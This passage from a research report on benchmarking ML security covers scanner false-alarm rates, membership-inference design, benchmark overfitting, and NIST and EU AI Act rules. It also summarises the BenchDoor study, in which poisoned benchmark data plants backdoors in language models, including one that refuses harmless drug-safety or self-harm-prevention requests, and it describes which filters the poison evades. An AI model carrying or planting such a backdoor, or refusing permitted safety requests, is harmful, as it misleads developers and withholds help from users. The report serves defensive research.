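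Keeping some models hidden makes the estimate of a scanner's false alarm rate less precise. If a scanner raises no false alarms on all 64 clean models of one combination, its true false alarm rate is at most about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. If the host publishes 16 pairs, uses 32 for the test and holds back 16, the limit from the test set rises to about 9%. Pooling the six combinations lowers the limit again, but only if the scanner does equally well on all of them. The models in one combination also share a data set, so a natural trigger in the data may cause the same false alarm in many of them, and even 64 models trained on digits provide evidence only about digits.

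Models trained on half the data will usually be less accurate and may overfit more than models trained on all of it, so they are better for comparing attacks than for estimating how vulnerable a released model is. Testing a defence also requires training more models, because the reference models need the same defence as the target. Repeating the whole design with adversarial training would double the number of models to 1,536.

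For large language models, this scheme is impractical because pretraining is too expensive to repeat 64 times. A host can instead fine-tune 64 copies of one public model, each on a random half of a smaller data set. This gives a sound membership test for the fine-tuning records, but not for the pretraining data, because all 64 copies share it.

The copies are also weaker as clean controls, because all 64 may inherit any natural trigger or unnoticed backdoor in the public model. The results would then be closer to a test of one model than of 64. For pretraining records, the practical alternative is a single model with a published training order, as in CheckMIABench. This provides a random split of members and non-members but only one training run. A benchmark for language models would therefore need separate sets for pretraining and fine-tuning, and several unrelated base models for its backdoor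 tests.

### Tuning to the benchmark

Developers will tune their methods to any benchmark that matters. MeanSparse's score rose against RobustBench's fixed attack and fell again when others adapted the attack to the method. Hiding the models helps, but each returned score reveals a little about them, and a team that submits every 12 hours gets about 730 scores a year.

TrojAI's experience suggests this leak is manageable, at least over a single round with a holdout set. The larger problem was detectors that worked well on only one round. The best remedy is for the benchmark to keep producing new test sets instead of relying on one permanent set. Because TrojAI's official containers could retrain themselves, a host could run last year's detectors on this year's models without help from the detectors' designers. A sharp drop in score would show that a method was overfitted to the old round.

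### The appeal of a single score

Liu and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.82) between models' vulnerability to membership inference and their vulnerability to model stealing. Overfitting helps the first attack and hinders the second. An average of the two scores could stay level while one risk rose and the other fell. Still, buyers and regulators like a single number, and a benchmark without one may lose users to a benchmark that has one.

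TrojAI ran into a similar difficulty when it scored methods for removing backdoors. It used a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ accuracy before)

In a round with language models, the leading entry scored 0.52. Another entry scored 0.30, although it had reduced the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. A reader who saw only the 0.30 might mistake the entry for a modest success.

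If users insist on a single verdict, the host can set a minimum score for each threat and for ordinary accuracy, and pass only models that meet every minimum. The separate scores should still appear next to the verdict, since a hospital and a maker of road-sign recognition systems will care about different scores.

### Benchmark data that carries a backdoor

A benchmark can also be a way to attack its users' models. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) showed that poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a model while raising its benchmark score. The higher score gives developers a reason to use the data.

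Researchers fine-tuned two language models, with three and four billion parameters, on three tasks. In one task, the poisoned examples taught the model to label any tweet about AI as negative, and in another, to refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or about drug safety. The five scenarios differed in whether the attacker controlled the training data, the benchmark's test data or both, and in how the developer used them. The attacker poisoned only 2% to 10% of the original examples. In all 30 combinations of model, task and scenario, the benchmark score rose, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new triggered inputs.

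A backdoor is most worrying when the benchmark score rises only slightly. When a developer trained one of the models directly on poisoned MMLU test questions, its score jumped from 58.7% to 99.0%, which should raise suspicion. With a poisoned training set and an untouched test, the score rose only from 61.3% to 63.6%, which looks like ordinary progress, yet the backdoor worked 95.8% of the time.

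Wu and colleagues had other language models paraphrase poisoned test questions, then discarded versions too close to the originals. This removed triggers made of rare words, but a trigger based on the topic of AI survived in more than 99% of the examples. Two existing filters also did badly. One flags unnatural text, and at a 5% false positive rate it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the others. The other flags examples that are hard for the model to learn, but the poisoned examples were easier to learn than the clean ones. Flagging the easy examples instead would have worked well here, though an attacker who knew this could make the poisoned examples harder to learn.

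Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, using only small models, and didn't test whether real developers would adopt the data. The backdoor worked at most 30% of the time when training used preferences between pairs of answers instead of examples to copy.

A host can close part of this route by keeping test data private so that nobody can train on it. A third party can still offer a poisoned training set for a legitimate benchmark, so a better score isn't evidence that new training data is safe. Developers can train with and without the new source, scan both models, and look for topics on which their answers differ. The kind of benchmark described here has the advantage of releasing mostly models to test, not data to train on. It will contain backdoored models by design, so each file needs a clear label and a checksum to keep it from ending up in a product.

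### What NIST and the EU ask of testers

Vassilev and colleagues intend NIST's taxonomy of attacks as a common language for other standards and for future guides on assessing the security of AI systems. It doesn't set a test or a pass mark. The current edition dates from March 2025, and in June 2025 NIST noted an error to correct in a later revision. Vassilev said in a presentation that the edition's new index allows precise references to attacks and could support products that check compliance. Testers can use the taxonomy's terms to name each attack and to describe the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

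The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems cover all three threats more or less explicitly. Under these rules, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system must have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Backdoors fall under the two kinds of poisoning. Membership inference presumably counts as an attack on confidentiality, although the article doesn't name it.

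The article sets no distance limit, detection rate or acceptable level of leakage. It requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its measured robustness under attack. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, working with organisations that specialise in them. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine learning research, partly to help people write the benchmarks.

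These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act, in part because the technical standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts

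The dates are fixed, so they won't move again automatically if the standards are still missing. Once the EU publishes the standards in its Official Journal, a provider who follows them will be presumed to conform, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Specific tests and limits are therefore most likely to appear in the standards. In general, a high-risk system on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.
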